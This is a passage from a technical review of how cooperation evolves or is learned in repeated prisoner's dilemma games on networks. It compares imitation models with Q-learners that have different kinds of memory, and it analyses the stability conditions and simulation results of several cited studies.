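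The study also let strategies evolve, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10. At a crosstalk rate of 0.5, generous strategies evolved on the ring and the lattice but not on the complete graph. Agents could copy anyone in the population, which prevented clusters of cooperators from forming. Sparse networks therefore favored cooperation without network reciprocity, because they made it easier for agents to respond to the right partner.

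In another version of the model, agents combine the current partner's last action with the average over all partners. Raising the weight on the average moves an agent gradually from partner-specific memory to a single count over all its neighbors. Raising this weight also made cooperation harder to maintain on every network in the study.

### Mistakes that grow with the number of partners

Keeping track of more partners may also cause more ordinary mistakes. Ohtsuki and Nowak add this to their model of TFT and constant defection on a graph. They assume that a TFT player chooses the wrong action with a probability s that rises with k toward one half, where its behavior is completely random. A parameter κ gives the number of partners at which s reaches one quarter. Their thresholds match the formula

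s = k/[2(k + κ)].

In an infinitely long game with any such mistakes, two TFT players earn an average of (b − c)/2 each per round. Against a defector, a TFT player loses sc per round and the defector gains sb.

It helps to calculate the threshold first without any effect of the graph on selection. By the one-third rule, selection favors a single TFT player if

(b − c)/2 − 2sc > sb.

Substituting the formula for s reduces this to b/c > 1 + 3k/κ. The threshold rises with k, even though agents compete with the whole population, because having more partners causes more mistakes. The table compares this threshold with those on a graph for κ = 10.

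| Partners (k) | Error rate | No graph effect | Birth-death | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.73 | 2.79 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 31 | 30.70 | 23.50 |

In the version with mistakes, going from 3 neighbors to 100 raises the death-birth threshold from 1.29 to 23.50, even though the games never end. The same change barely affected the threshold in the version without mistakes at w = 0.9. Most of the increase comes from the mistakes. With 100 partners, the graph lowers the threshold by about a quarter under death-birth updating and by only 1 percent under birth-death updating.

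Agents with better memories can manage more partners. If κ is 50, the death-birth threshold is 1.43 with ten partners and 6.50 with a hundred. If κ is 5, the threshold rises to 3.98 with ten partners and 37.66 with a hundred.

Ohtsuki and Nowak conclude that direct reciprocity works only when each individual has meaningful interactions with a few others. Their model does not support a claim this strong, because they chose the error formula for illustration and did not measure how often people or other agents make mistakes. TFT is also unusually bad at recovering from mistakes, and a more forgiving strategy might tolerate more partners. The calculation does show that limits of memory can produce a threshold that rises with k, which looks like a sign of network reciprocity.

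### Copying one edge at a time

Giving agents a separate action for each neighbor can also change models in which agents copy their neighbors. *Interactive diversity promotes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2016) lets each agent cooperate with some neighbors and defect against others. To update its action toward one neighbor, an agent picks any of its neighbors at random. If the chosen neighbor has a higher total payoff than the agent, the agent may copy the action that neighbor took toward it.

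These agents have no explicit strategy of reciprocity, but the copying rule produces some reciprocity. When an agent with four neighbors updates how it treats one of them, it considers copying that same neighbor a quarter of the time. If it does copy that neighbor, it returns the treatment it received, as a TFT player would. The rest of the time, it may treat that neighbor the way a different neighbor treated it, which resembles crosstalk. Cooperation in this model therefore does not result purely from network reciprocity.

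Su and colleagues let agents choose a separate action for each neighbor. On networks with an average of four neighbors, this led to more cooperation in most prisoner's dilemmas than the usual model, in which each agent uses one action for everyone. Agents inside a cluster of cooperators could help each other while defecting against outsiders, which made the cluster harder to exploit. Cooperation also survived in highly connected populations, where it collapsed in the usual model.

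On scale-free networks, however, separate actions lowered the overall level of cooperation when the temptation to defect was small. Cooperators took over the population if players used one action for all neighbors, but cooperation and defection coexisted if players chose a separate action for each neighbor.

The result also depends on whom agents copy. In *Diverse strategic identities induce dynamical states in evolutionary games* (2020), an agent again has a separate action for each neighbor, but it copies the action its highest-earning neighbor took toward it. Cooperation and defection then coexist in proportions that keep changing, and sometimes the whole population shifts from one to the other.

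## What reward learners settle on with and without memory

Reward learners do not copy successful neighbors, so cooperation cannot spread among them by imitation. Geng and colleagues worked out which strategies these learners can settle on. Their main example is Q-learning, a simple and widely studied form of reinforcement learning.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation it can observe. This number, the Q-value, estimates the total reward from taking that action now and the best-rated actions afterwards. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the learner takes action a in situation o, earns r and then observes situation o′. It changes one entry in the table:

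new Q(o, a) = old Q(o, a) + α[r + γ × (highest Q-value at o′) − old Q(o, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an estimate toward its new target. Suppose two learners are cooperating in the example game (b = 3, c = 1), with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and one of them values cooperation after mutual cooperation at 18. It earns 2 and expects to be in the same situation next round, so the target is 2 + 0.9 × 18 = 18.2, and the estimate rises to 18.02. If both keep cooperating, the estimate approaches its true value of 20.

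The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. With two actions, half of these random picks are the action with the higher Q-value, so a learner with ε = 0.1 takes the other action 5 percent of the time.

To test a strategy, Geng and colleagues suppose that all agents already prefer the actions it prescribes. They then calculate the long-run value of taking each action in each situation and returning to the strategy afterwards. The strategy passes if the prescribed action has the strictly higher value in every situation. They prove that if a strategy passes, small disturbances to the Q-values die out, at least when learning steps are small. When exploration is rare, the same test applies to actor-critic learning, which adjusts action probabilities directly.

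Passing the test means that learners who have adopted a strategy tend to keep it. It does not mean that they will find it.

### Why a fixed graph does not help memoryless learners

In the one-shot donation game, defection's value is exactly c higher than cooperation's at every exploration rate, because a memoryless partner cannot respond to defection. Therefore, only mutual defection passes the test.

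The same is true of the public goods game, in which each contributor puts c into a pot that is multiplied by r and shared equally among the group. A contributor's own c returns rc divided by the group size to them, which is less than c because r is smaller than the group size.

Placing the learners on a fixed graph does not change the comparison. Defecting still saves c on every edge, so a learner inside a cluster of cooperators gains as much from defecting as one surrounded by defectors. Clusters matter under the b/c > k rule because agents with different neighbors compete for the same site. A learner only compares its own two actions, and its neighbors are the same whichever it takes.

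Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, found a consistent result in simulations of a related rule, in which agents choose the best reply to what their neighbors did in the previous round. When the population started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, the results on lattices, random networks and scale-free networks were practically the same as in a well-mixed population. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply is always to defect. When agents copied their highest-earning neighbor, the network raised cooperation in that game.

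### Win-stay lose-shift and Grim

A learner with one round of memory observes which of the four outcomes, CC, CD, DC or DD, occurred in the previous round, so it can learn that its partner treats it differently after a defection. It can adopt any of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules.

Usui and Ueda (2021, *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*) checked all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies for two players who take turns learning the best reply to each other. Only three are generally the best reply to themselves: always defect (ALLD), Grim, and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). Geng and colleagues found the same three and also examined the effects of exploration.

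The condition for WSLS follows from comparing cooperation with a single deviation. Two WSLS players who cooperate earn b − c each in this round and the next. If one defects instead, it earns b now. Both then defect in the next round, because their last actions differed, and earn nothing. After that they return to cooperating, so later rounds are the same either way. Cooperating is better if

(b − c) + γ(b − c) > b,

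which simplifies to γ > c/(b − c). The same comparison applies after mutual defection, when both players are about to cooperate again. After a mismatch, WSLS prescribes defection, which is always the better choice there because the partner is about to defect too.

WSLS is never stable at b/c = 2, because γ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. It is stable at b/c = 3 if γ exceeds 0.5, and at b/c = 5 if γ exceeds 0.25.

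A Grim player never cooperates again after a defection, so a milder condition is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. A player who defects against Grim gets b once, while one who keeps cooperating gets (b − c)/(1 − γ) in total, so cooperating is better if γ > c/b. This condition has the same form as w > c/b for reciprocators in a well-mixed population.

However, Grim can become unstable when learners explore. A partner who is punishing a learner will sometimes cooperate by accident, and if the learner cooperates in the same round, the outcome is CC and both go back to cooperating. A patient learner may then do better by cooperating every round, losing c each time, until such an accident happens, instead of defecting as Grim prescribes. Grim is therefore stable only if γ is below an upper limit as well as above a lower one. The table shows the values of γ at which each strategy is stable,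 calculated from the formulas of Geng and colleagues.

| b/c | WSLS, very rare exploration | WSLS, ε = 0.1 | Grim, very rare exploration | Grim, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | never | above 0.50 | above 0.58 |
| 3 | above 0.50 | above 0.65 | above 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.97 |
| 5 | above 0.25 | above 0.32 | above 0.20 | 0.23 to 0.89 |

Even where Grim is stable, it produces little cooperation among learners who explore. With ε = 0.1, one accidental defection ends cooperation, and both players must then cooperate by accident in the same round to restart it. Two Grim players cooperate with each other in about 2.5 percent of rounds, compared with about 82 percent for two WSLS players. At b/c = 2, where only Grim and ALLD can be stable, learners with one round of memory are therefore unlikely to sustain cooperation.

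These thresholds apply on any graph if a learner keeps a separate table for each neighbor, chooses a separate action for each, and looks ahead to its next meeting with that neighbor.

### Why learners abandon tit-for-tat

TFT is the standard reciprocator in graph models, but learners do not settle on it. Suppose a learner's partner plays TFT and has just defected by accident while the learner cooperated. The partner will cooperate in the next round. If the learner follows TFT and retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other, and the learner earns b, then −c, then b again. If it forgives the defection, both cooperate from then on. Over the next two rounds, forgiving is better if

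(b − c) + γ(b − c) > b − γc,

which simplifies to γ > c/b.

This is also the condition for cooperating with a TFT partner in the first place. A learner patient enough to cooperate is therefore patient enough to forgive, so its best reply to TFT is ALLC. A less patient learner does best with ALLD. TFT is as good as either only when γ = c/b, because the learner is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every situation.

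TFT does better in Ohtsuki and Nowak's main model, which leaves out both mistakes and forgiving strategies. A learner that explores repeatedly reaches situations where forgiveness earns more reward, so it gains by switching from TFT to ALLC, unlike in the neutral drift described earlier. ALLC is not stable either, because the best reply to it is to defect.

### From defection to cooperation

ALLD passes the test at every discount factor, so even when WSLS is stable, learners may stay with defection. The outcome depends partly on their starting values and partly on chance.

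Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that learners can leave defection if their initial Q-values are optimistic enough. In their setting, both players use the same Q-table, so without exploration they always act alike and only CC and DD can occur.

While both players defect, the value of defecting after DD falls toward its true level, which is zero in the donation game. If the initial value of cooperating after DD is higher than that, the players eventually try cooperation. At first they still defect after CC, so they alternate between CC and DD. The value of defecting after CC then falls too, and once it drops below the value of cooperating after CC, they play WSLS. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners who explore a little.

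Sharing a table rules out much of the exploitation that could occur between two independent learners. Geng and colleagues simulated independent learners that initially preferred defection in every situation, with b/c = 5 and γ = 0.999. These learners also moved from ALLD to WSLS as exploration fell from 1 to 0.01. At γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.01, Grim is already above its upper limit, so WSLS is the only stable way to cooperate. The learners could escape defection because each update used a limited sample of interactions, and random variation in the samples sometimes shifted the Q-values enough to change the preferred action.

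Random variation can also push learners out of cooperation. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied pairs of memory-one learners that never stop exploring. Because these learners keep switching between strategies, Meylahn and Schäfer measured how much time the learners spent on each one, and found that they spent almost no time on Grim.

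To predict whether cooperation or defection would take up more of the time, they compared how easily random variation could dislodge WSLS and ALLD. For each strategy, they found the situation in which the preferred action has the smallest lead over the other. In the donation game with rare exploration, this lead is γ(b − c) − c for WSLS and c for ALLD. WSLS is therefore harder to dislodge if

γ > 2c/(b − c),

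or exactly twice the value needed for stability.

In the example game, γ would have to exceed 1. WSLS can be stable in that game, but this rule predicts that learners who keep exploring will spend more time defecting. At b/c = 5, the threshold for γ is 0.5 with rare exploration and 0.63 at ε = 0.1.

The rule is a heuristic, but it performed well in simulations of 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters. It scored between 0.85 and 0.95 at classifying these combinations as mostly cooperative or mostly not, where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. These simulations used exploration rates between 0.1 and 0.2, so the rule is less well tested for learners that rarely explore.

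### Cooperation caused by too little exploration

Memoryless learners can also appear to cooperate, although mutual defection is their only equilibrium by the test above. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, traced this apparent cooperation to how a Q-learner updates its value estimates, which it does only for the action it has just taken.

In the example game, two memoryless learners who care only about immediate rewards rate cooperation at about 2 while both cooperate. Now and then one tries defecting and earns 3, so its rating of defection slowly rises. Eventually it prefers to defect, and its partner soon does the same. Both then earn 0, and their rating of defection falls quickly because they choose it nearly every round. They now rarely cooperate, so their rating of cooperation stays near 2. Once their rating of defection drops below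 that, they go back to cooperating.

The learners compare the two actions unfairly. Their rating of cooperation comes mainly from rounds in which the partner cooperated, while much of what lowers their rating of defection comes from rounds in which the partner defected. If they compared the two actions against the same behavior by the partner, defection would always be better by 1.

Geng and colleagues calculated that this false cooperation can persist when

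ε < 1 − √(c/b).

The limit, above which only defection remains, is about 0.29 at b/c = 2, 0.42 at b/c = 3 and 0.55 at b/c = 5. In the example game, their formula implies that the learners prefer cooperation about 97 percent of the time at ε = 0.1 and about two thirds of the time at ε = 0.4, just below the limit.

This calculation assumes that the two learners start with identical, sufficiently optimistic Q-values and learn in very small steps, so that their values stay identical. Real learning steps are larger and depend on chance, so the values eventually diverge. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, proved that if exploration is rare but never stops, memoryless learners spend nearly all their time in mutual defection in the long run. In their simulations, learners reached mutual defection even in a game equivalent to b/c of about 14, where defecting against a cooperator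 earns only 7 percent more than cooperating.

Learners can take a very long time to settle, though, especially when defecting brings only a small gain. A simulation that stops too early may therefore show cooperation that would later have collapsed.

Xu and Zhao also found that less exploration does not always mean more false cooperation. When they cut the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 and lengthened the simulations correspondingly, cooperation fell at benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) up to about 4. Banchio and Mantegazza's small-step theory predicted the opposite. Simulations with ordinary learning rates need not exactly follow the limit of 0.55 at b/c = 5, so it is best treated as a warning sign.

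False cooperation disappears if learners update both actions at the same speed. For example, after each round a learner could also update the action it didn't take, using what that action would have earned against the partner's actual move. Xu and Zhao proved that learners of this kind end up at mutual defection from any starting values, even without exploring.

### A threshold for group size

Geng and colleagues also derive a condition they call network reciprocity, but its mechanism differs from the one behind the b/c > k rule. Their agents play public goods games in groups, and each agent can belong to several. Each group's environment is either prosperous, with multiplication factor r_A, or degraded, with a lower factor r_B. Each defector makes a prosperous environment more likely to degrade, and a degraded one recovers only if everyone cooperates. Learners observe the state of the environment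 but not who did what.

In the prosperous state, a contributor pays c and gets back r_A·c divided by the group size. Contributing also lowers the chance of degradation by one divided by the group size. If degradation does occur and everyone cooperates, the environment recovers after one round, so each member loses (r_A − r_B)c, discounted by γ. Adding up these effects, contributing is worthwhile if

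group size < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B).

This is enough to make cooperation stable in both states if γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, because helping a degraded environment recover is then worthwhile. With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the limit on group size is about 4.4, so groups of three or four can sustain cooperation.

On the left side of this condition, Geng and colleagues use k for group size, although it usually stands for the number of neighbors. The condition does not depend on how many groups an agent belongs to or how cooperators are arranged on the network, so a single isolated group would have the same threshold. Cooperation is stable because defecting damages an environment that the defector will need in the next round. If the environment never changed, r_A and r_B would be equal and the condition would require a group smaller than r_A. In groups that small, a contributor gets back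 more than it puts in, so there is no dilemma.

The network did separately affect the speed of learning. In simulations with groups of three, agents reached cooperation sooner when they belonged to fewer groups. These agents averaged fewer interactions between updates, so their Q-values fluctuated more, which made it easier for the agents to escape defection. A sparse network can therefore speed up cooperation among learners without bringing cooperators together.

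### Learning whole strategies

A learner can also choose among strategies instead of single actions. Geng and colleagues gave agents 100 reactive strategies, each defined by its chances of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. Agents learned how often to use each strategy based on its long-run payoff against the strategies the population was using, with b/c = 5.

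When agents learned over strategies, tit-for-tat (TFT) emerged again. Starting from an equal mix, the agents first favored a strategy close to ALLD, then one close to TFT, and then a generous version of TFT that forgave about a quarter of defections. After that they cycled among the generous strategy, ALLC and a strategy that does the opposite of TFT, while cooperation stayed close to 100 percent. TFT could serve as an intermediate step because agents judged it by its overall payoff, so it did not have to prescribe the best action in every situation.

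The replicator equation applies again, with its variable now being how often an agent uses a strategy rather than the strategy's share of a population. But this is the version for a well-mixed population. All the agents have the same mix of strategies and none copies a neighbor, so the clusters that network reciprocity depends on cannot form.

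## Simulations of learners with memory on graphs

The stability conditions for WSLS and Grim require each learner to have a separate record of both players' last actions for every neighbor, but few simulations of learners on graphs provide this. In most, the learner observes something simpler, such as how many neighbors cooperated, which limits what it can learn.

### Learners that count their cooperating neighbors

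Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 Q-learners on a square lattice and varied the number of neighbors, k, from 1 to 12. Payoffs come from a donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11. In each round, a learner chooses one action for all its neighbors and receives its average payoff per neighbor. It then observes how many neighbors cooperated, but not which ones, and does not observe its own last action.

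The learning rate α was 0.1, the discount factor γ was 0.9 and the exploration rate ε was 0.01. Each simulation ran for two million rounds, and Ku and colleagues measured cooperation over the last 10,000.

With one neighbor, learners cooperated only when they explored. Cooperation peaked with three neighbors (k = 3) and declined with more. At the peak, learners typically cooperated for about 6 rounds in a row and then defected for about 15, so they cooperated in a little under a third of rounds. With 12 neighbors, they went back to defecting after a single round of cooperation.

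At a b/c ratio of 11, the b/c > k rule predicts that selection would favor unconditional cooperators on this lattice for any number of neighbors k up to 10, so it gives no reason to expect a peak at three.

Ku and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between having enough information and being able to learn from it. A learner with one neighbor knows too little to detect opportunities for reciprocity. With three neighbors, a learner has four situations to learn about. With 12, it has 13 and hardly ever encounters the most cooperative ones, so its learning is still incomplete after two million rounds. In support of this explanation, a higher learning rate reduced cooperation among learners with few neighbors but increased it among those with a large number, who have little experience of many situations.

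More learners preferred to cooperate when more of their neighbors had cooperated. The preference for cooperation was strongest at k = 3 in almost every situation, but even at k = 3 the average learner rated defection above cooperation in every situation.

Cooperation does not seem to require clusters of cooperators. Ku and colleagues saw no obvious spatial patterns. They also calculated how much cooperation the learned preferences would produce if the arrangement of agents on the lattice made no difference. The calculation reproduced the rise and fall in cooperation, though it was less accurate for two to four neighbors. It does not show whether the lattice influenced which preferences the agents learned.

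Cooperation also became negligible at every k when γ was 0.7 or lower. This suggests that cooperation depended on the learners' expectations about future rewards, which play no part in network reciprocity.

Increasing k changes how much information each agent has, but it also reduces each agent's influence on what its neighbors observe. Suppose that an agent cooperates if at least half of its neighbors did, and that each of its other neighbors cooperates with probability one half. A single neighbor's choice then changes the agent's decision 38 percent of the time if k is 4, but only 23 percent if k is 12. A learner with many neighbors therefore has less to gain by cooperating, however well it learns.

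Part of the initial rise in cooperation with k may have another cause. Each player draws its k neighbors at random from the nearest sites. If players draw independently, the chance that a neighbor has drawn the player in return is 25% at k = 1, 75% at k = 3 and 100% at k = 4. At k = 1, most neighbors would therefore never observe the player's action and could not reciprocate.

### Hubs that defect

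Ku and colleagues repeated the simulations on scale-free networks, where links are mutual. Agents with four neighbors cooperated most, while the hubs, which have the most neighbors, almost always defected.

Models of imitation give the opposite result. *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation* (Santos and Pacheco, 2005) found that hubs typically cooperate and support cooperation in the rest of the network.

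The example game (b = 3, c = 1) shows why. A hub that defects against 20 cooperators earns 60 in total, far more than any of its neighbors, so they copy it. Once they all defect, it earns nothing. A hub that cooperates with 20 cooperators earns 40, and its income stays high because neighbors that copy it also cooperate.

A learning hub has no such influence, because its neighbors do not observe its payoff or copy its action. It also has much more to learn, since a hub with 50 neighbors must distinguish 51 situations, compared with 5 for an agent with four neighbors.

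The two models also calculate payoffs differently. Santos and Pacheco added up each agent's payoffs, whereas Ku and colleagues averaged them over neighbors. Averaging makes little difference to a learner, which compares only its own two actions, but it would remove much of a hub's advantage among imitators. In the illustration, the cooperating hub would average 2, while a defector with only cooperating neighbors would average 3. The two results may therefore differ less if imitators also use average payoffs.

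### Deep Q-learners on three types of graph

Son and colleagues used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. They placed 32 learners on each graph, with b/c = 5, γ = 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.05. In each round, every learner played a randomly chosen neighbor, and its other neighbors could choose it as well. Before each game, it observed its opponent's last action, and it could act differently in each game. After 100,000 rounds, Son and colleagues measured how often both players defected.

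They generated 100 graphs of each of three types:

- In Erdős–Rényi graphs, every pair of agents has the same chance of being linked. Most graphs ended in complete mutual defection when this chance was above 0.2, which corresponds to an average of about six neighbors.
- Barabási–Albert graphs are scale-free. Mutual defection rose with the number of links that each new agent made as the graph grew.
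- Watts–Strogatz graphs start as a ring on which everyone has four neighbors, and some of the links are then moved at random. Mutual defection rose with the share of links moved.

In all three types of graph, mutual defection was more common when the average path between two agents had fewer links. In the Watts–Strogatz graphs, for example, mutual defection made up less than 60 percent of games when the average path was longer than 3.5 links, and could exceed 90 percent when the average path was shorter than 3.

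Mutual defection can decrease without much mutual cooperation, because one player may exploit the other in the remaining games. If everyone acted at random, both players would defect in only a quarter of games.

The learners' memory also does not appear to be partner-specific. Son and colleagues define it as the opponent's action history and do not limit this history to games with the learner. Their design builds on *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), where everyone can see every agent's most recent actions. A learner would then see what its opponent last did to anyone, which is closer to a reputation than to a record of their own games. The learner could also mistake a reciprocator that had just punished someone else for a defector.

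### Do more neighbors make a learner less patient?

Son and colleagues argue that having more neighbors has a similar effect to lowering the discount factor γ. Against a tit-for-tat player, a learner does best by always cooperating if γ is above c/b, which is 0.2 in their game. But a learner with many neighbors rarely plays the same one twice in a row, so its next opponent is likely to have a different strategy. They conclude that such a learner is more likely to prefer defection.

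The size of this effect is easy to calculate if each neighbor remembers only what the learner did to it. If the learner plays one of its k neighbors at random in each game, the chance that a particular neighbor comes up is p = 1/k. The next meeting with that neighbor happens after n games with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and the learner discounts it by γⁿ. Adding up over all n gives the average weight on the next meeting:

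pγ / [1 − (1 − p)γ].

With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.96 for an agent with 4 neighbors, 0.94 for 6 and 0.76 for 31, the most neighbors any agent could have in these simulations. It would fall to 0.2 only with about 396 neighbors. So waiting longer to meet the same neighbor again cannot make defection the better choice on any of these graphs, at least against neighbors that play tit-for-tat.

If everyone can see the learner's last action, the number of neighbors matters even less, because whoever plays the learner next can punish a defection immediately, whether or not they have met before. If a fraction q of its neighbors are reciprocators, the learner does better to cooperate when γq exceeds c/b. At γ = 0.99, just over a fifth of its neighbors would have to be reciprocators, whatever the value of k.

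The argument also cannot explain the results on Watts–Strogatz graphs, as Son and colleagues acknowledge, because the average number of neighbors there is always four. They suggest instead that defection spreads faster when paths are short. Faster spread could explain why defection takes over sooner, but it is less clear why speed would still matter after 100,000 rounds in a population of 32. Moving links shortens paths, but it also breaks up triangles and gives some agents more neighbors than others, so path length may not be the cause.

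Incentives alone, then, do not explain why learners on denser graphs defect. The learners may instead have trouble discovering that cooperation pays.

### Retaliation that a learner cannot trace

One such difficulty follows from the way Q-learning updates its estimates. Suppose a learner in the example game observes only its partner's last action, and the partner plays tit-for-tat:

1. Both have been cooperating, and the learner tries defecting. It earns 3 instead of 2. It then observes that its partner cooperated, so its estimate of defection includes the high value of having a cooperative partner.
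2. In the next round, the learner cooperates again while its partner retaliates. The learner loses 1, and this lowers its estimate of cooperation.

When its defection leads to a loss, the learner thus attributes that loss to cooperation. As long as neither player changes strategy, the learner's estimate for defection settles on average c above its estimate for cooperation in every situation. A memoryless learner reaches the same result.

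Learners that also observe their own last action avoid this problem. After defecting, they can distinguish the state in which the partner is about to retaliate, and the low value of that state reduces their estimate of the value of defecting. This is how Geng and colleagues' learners can sustain WSLS.

Anastassacos and colleagues report a result that fits this account. Their learners observed only the opponent's last action, and each payoff was 1 higher than in the example game. When two learners played only each other, both learned to defect every time. Their discount factor was 0.99, about three times the minimum at which cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is worthwhile.

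The learners in the simulations by Son and colleagues and by Ku and colleagues have the same problem, since they don't observe their own last action. This is consistent with the finding that the average learner on the lattice preferred defection in every situation, even at k = 3. Any cooperation in these simulations probably depends on estimates that keep changing as neighbors learn, and it may partly resemble the false cooperation described in the previous section.

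This might also help explain the effect of density. False cooperation between two learners depends on one learner's defection soon leading the other to defect, which lowers the first learner's estimate of defection's value. But an agent with 31 neighbors has little effect on what any one of them learns. A hub's average payoff also fluctuates less than that of an agent with a few neighbors, so the hub may learn more reliably that defection earns c more in the short run. In that case hubs would defect because they reliably learn the wrong lesson, not because their learning is incomplete. If incomplete learning left hubs acting almost at random, they would cooperate about half the time, but they almost never cooperate.

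Neither study tested these possibilities.

### Choosing partners and recognizing them

Learners can overcome this difficulty if cooperation affects who plays with them. In the main simulations of Anastassacos and colleagues, each agent saw everyone's last action and chose a partner for each round. Agents first learned to defect, then to choose partners who had cooperated and exploit them. From about 5,000 training episodes, agents began retaliating against exploiters, and by about 15,000 most cooperated and behaved much like tit-for-tat players. When the simulation paired agents at random, they learned to defect and kept defecting.

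Son and colleagues used a similar design to study how information about opponents affects cooperation. Any of the 32 agents could choose any other as a partner, so the graph was complete. The agents saw their opponent's last 1, 5 or 10 actions, with or without a number identifying the opponent. Each version ran 20 times for 200,000 rounds.

Without identities, a longer history made no significant difference to the final level of mutual cooperation, but it delayed cooperation. Cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds with a history of one action, compared with about 100,000 for the longer histories. Son and colleagues explain that a longer history helps defectors tell unconditional cooperators from retaliators, who sometimes defect. Defectors can then avoid the retaliators and keep exploiting the unconditional cooperators.

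When agents saw only one past action, identities sharply reduced cooperation, with mutual cooperation falling below 30 percent of games. With identities and a history of 5 or 10 actions, it exceeded 50 percent. According to Son and colleagues, identities give cooperators more to learn than defectors, because a defector has to learn only how to treat the partner it has chosen, while a cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn to retaliate against each defector among them.

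When agents observe one past action, identities also increase the number of possible observations from 2 to 62, because an agent can see either action from each of 31 opponents. On a sparse graph, an agent with four neighbors would have only 8 possible observations. Son and colleagues did not give agents identities in their simulations on sparse graphs, so it is unclear whether identities would reduce cooperation there.

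Identities also do not make the memory partner-specific, because the history that an agent sees still appears to include its opponent's actions toward everyone.

### Learners that observe only their own last action

In several recent lattice studies, learners observe only their own last action, so they cannot reciprocate. In those discussed below, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns between 1 and 2 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0.

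Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, found little cooperation when such learners filled a square lattice. They attribute this to the fact that the learners have no information about their surroundings and so cannot form clusters.

Cooperation rose as agents were removed, but this was not a sign of reciprocity. When only a tenth of the sites are occupied, about two thirds of agents have no neighbors. These agents earn nothing whatever they do, so they choose at random and cooperate about half the time. Emptying a lattice can therefore raise measured cooperation simply by isolating agents. The payoffs also contribute to the rise, since even an agent surrounded by defectors loses nothing by cooperating.

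Clusters did appear in one version in which learners could copy their most successful neighbor or move to an empty site. They formed when movement was slow and about 60 percent of the sites were occupied. At most other densities and rates of movement, cooperation disappeared.

Other studies raise cooperation by changing the reward. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, reward learners partly for their payoff and partly for their own reputation. Reputation ranges from 0 to 100, rising by one point when a learner cooperates and falling by one when it defects. Without the reputation reward, cooperation was low. As the weight of that reward increased, cooperators formed larger clusters, although these were less compact than in models of imitation.

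Du and colleagues attribute the increase to stronger network reciprocity, but the reward also favors cooperation directly. Suppose a defector earns 1.02 from a cooperator. An agent with four cooperating neighbors and a reputation in the middle of the scale then gets a higher immediate reward from cooperating once reputation makes up about half of the total. At that point the agent faces no dilemma and would cooperate even without the benefits of clustering.

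Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, also reward agents for reputation and let those with a lower reputation than their neighbors explore more. This produced more cooperation than a fixed exploration rate did. When reputation had a moderate weight in the reward, the lattice settled into a checkerboard of cooperators with high reputations and defectors with low ones, where cooperators persisted without any cooperating neighbors. With a greater weight, nearly all agents cooperated.

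### How the observation limits what learners can do

Two further studies use observations that combine a learner's own action with those of its neighbors. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each learner on a square lattice count the cooperators among itself and its four neighbors. A count of one can mean that only the learner cooperated or that only one neighbor did.

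Large clusters of cooperators formed in this model, and the whole population could cooperate at a b/c of about 3.4, which is too low for unconditional cooperators on a square lattice under the b/c > k rule. But the learners' reward includes their neighbors' average payoff, weighted by the neighbors' average reputation (from 0 to 1). At this b/c, cooperating gives the higher immediate reward once the neighbors' average reputation exceeds about 0.54. Clusters help because cooperators have high reputations, which increase the weight on others' payoffs in their neighbors' rewards.

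*Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (Weng and Lee, 2025) comes closer to partner-specific memory. Each agent runs a separate Q-learning process for every neighbor and can act differently toward each. It observes whether zero, one or two members of the pair cooperated in the last round. This is enough information to play WSLS, which cooperates after zero or two and defects after one, but not tit-for-tat, because a count of one doesn't show which member cooperated.

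According to the conditions in the previous section, WSLS should be stable when agents rarely explore, for all the payoffs that Weng and Lee use and any number of neighbors. Their simulations do not isolate the effect of this stability, because agents can also replace a neighbor that exploited them. Cooperation was highest when agents could change neighbors freely.

The table compares the designs, along with the full memory-one record that Geng and colleagues analyze.

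| The learner observes | It can | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Its own last action | repeat or switch its action | respond to its neighbors' actions |
| How many neighbors cooperated | cooperate when enough neighbors do | tell which neighbor defected |
| How many cooperated, including itself | cooperate when enough agents do | always separate its own action from its neighbors' |
| Its opponent's last action toward anyone | refuse to help a recent defector | tell whom the opponent defected against |
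| How many in each pair cooperated | play WSLS or Grim with each neighbor | play tit-for-tat |
| Both actions in each pair | play any memory-one strategy with each neighbor | respond to earlier rounds |

The term "learners with memory" covers very different agents. A result for learners that count cooperators, for example, may not apply to learners that keep a record for each neighbor.

### Why sparse graphs can help both imitators and learners

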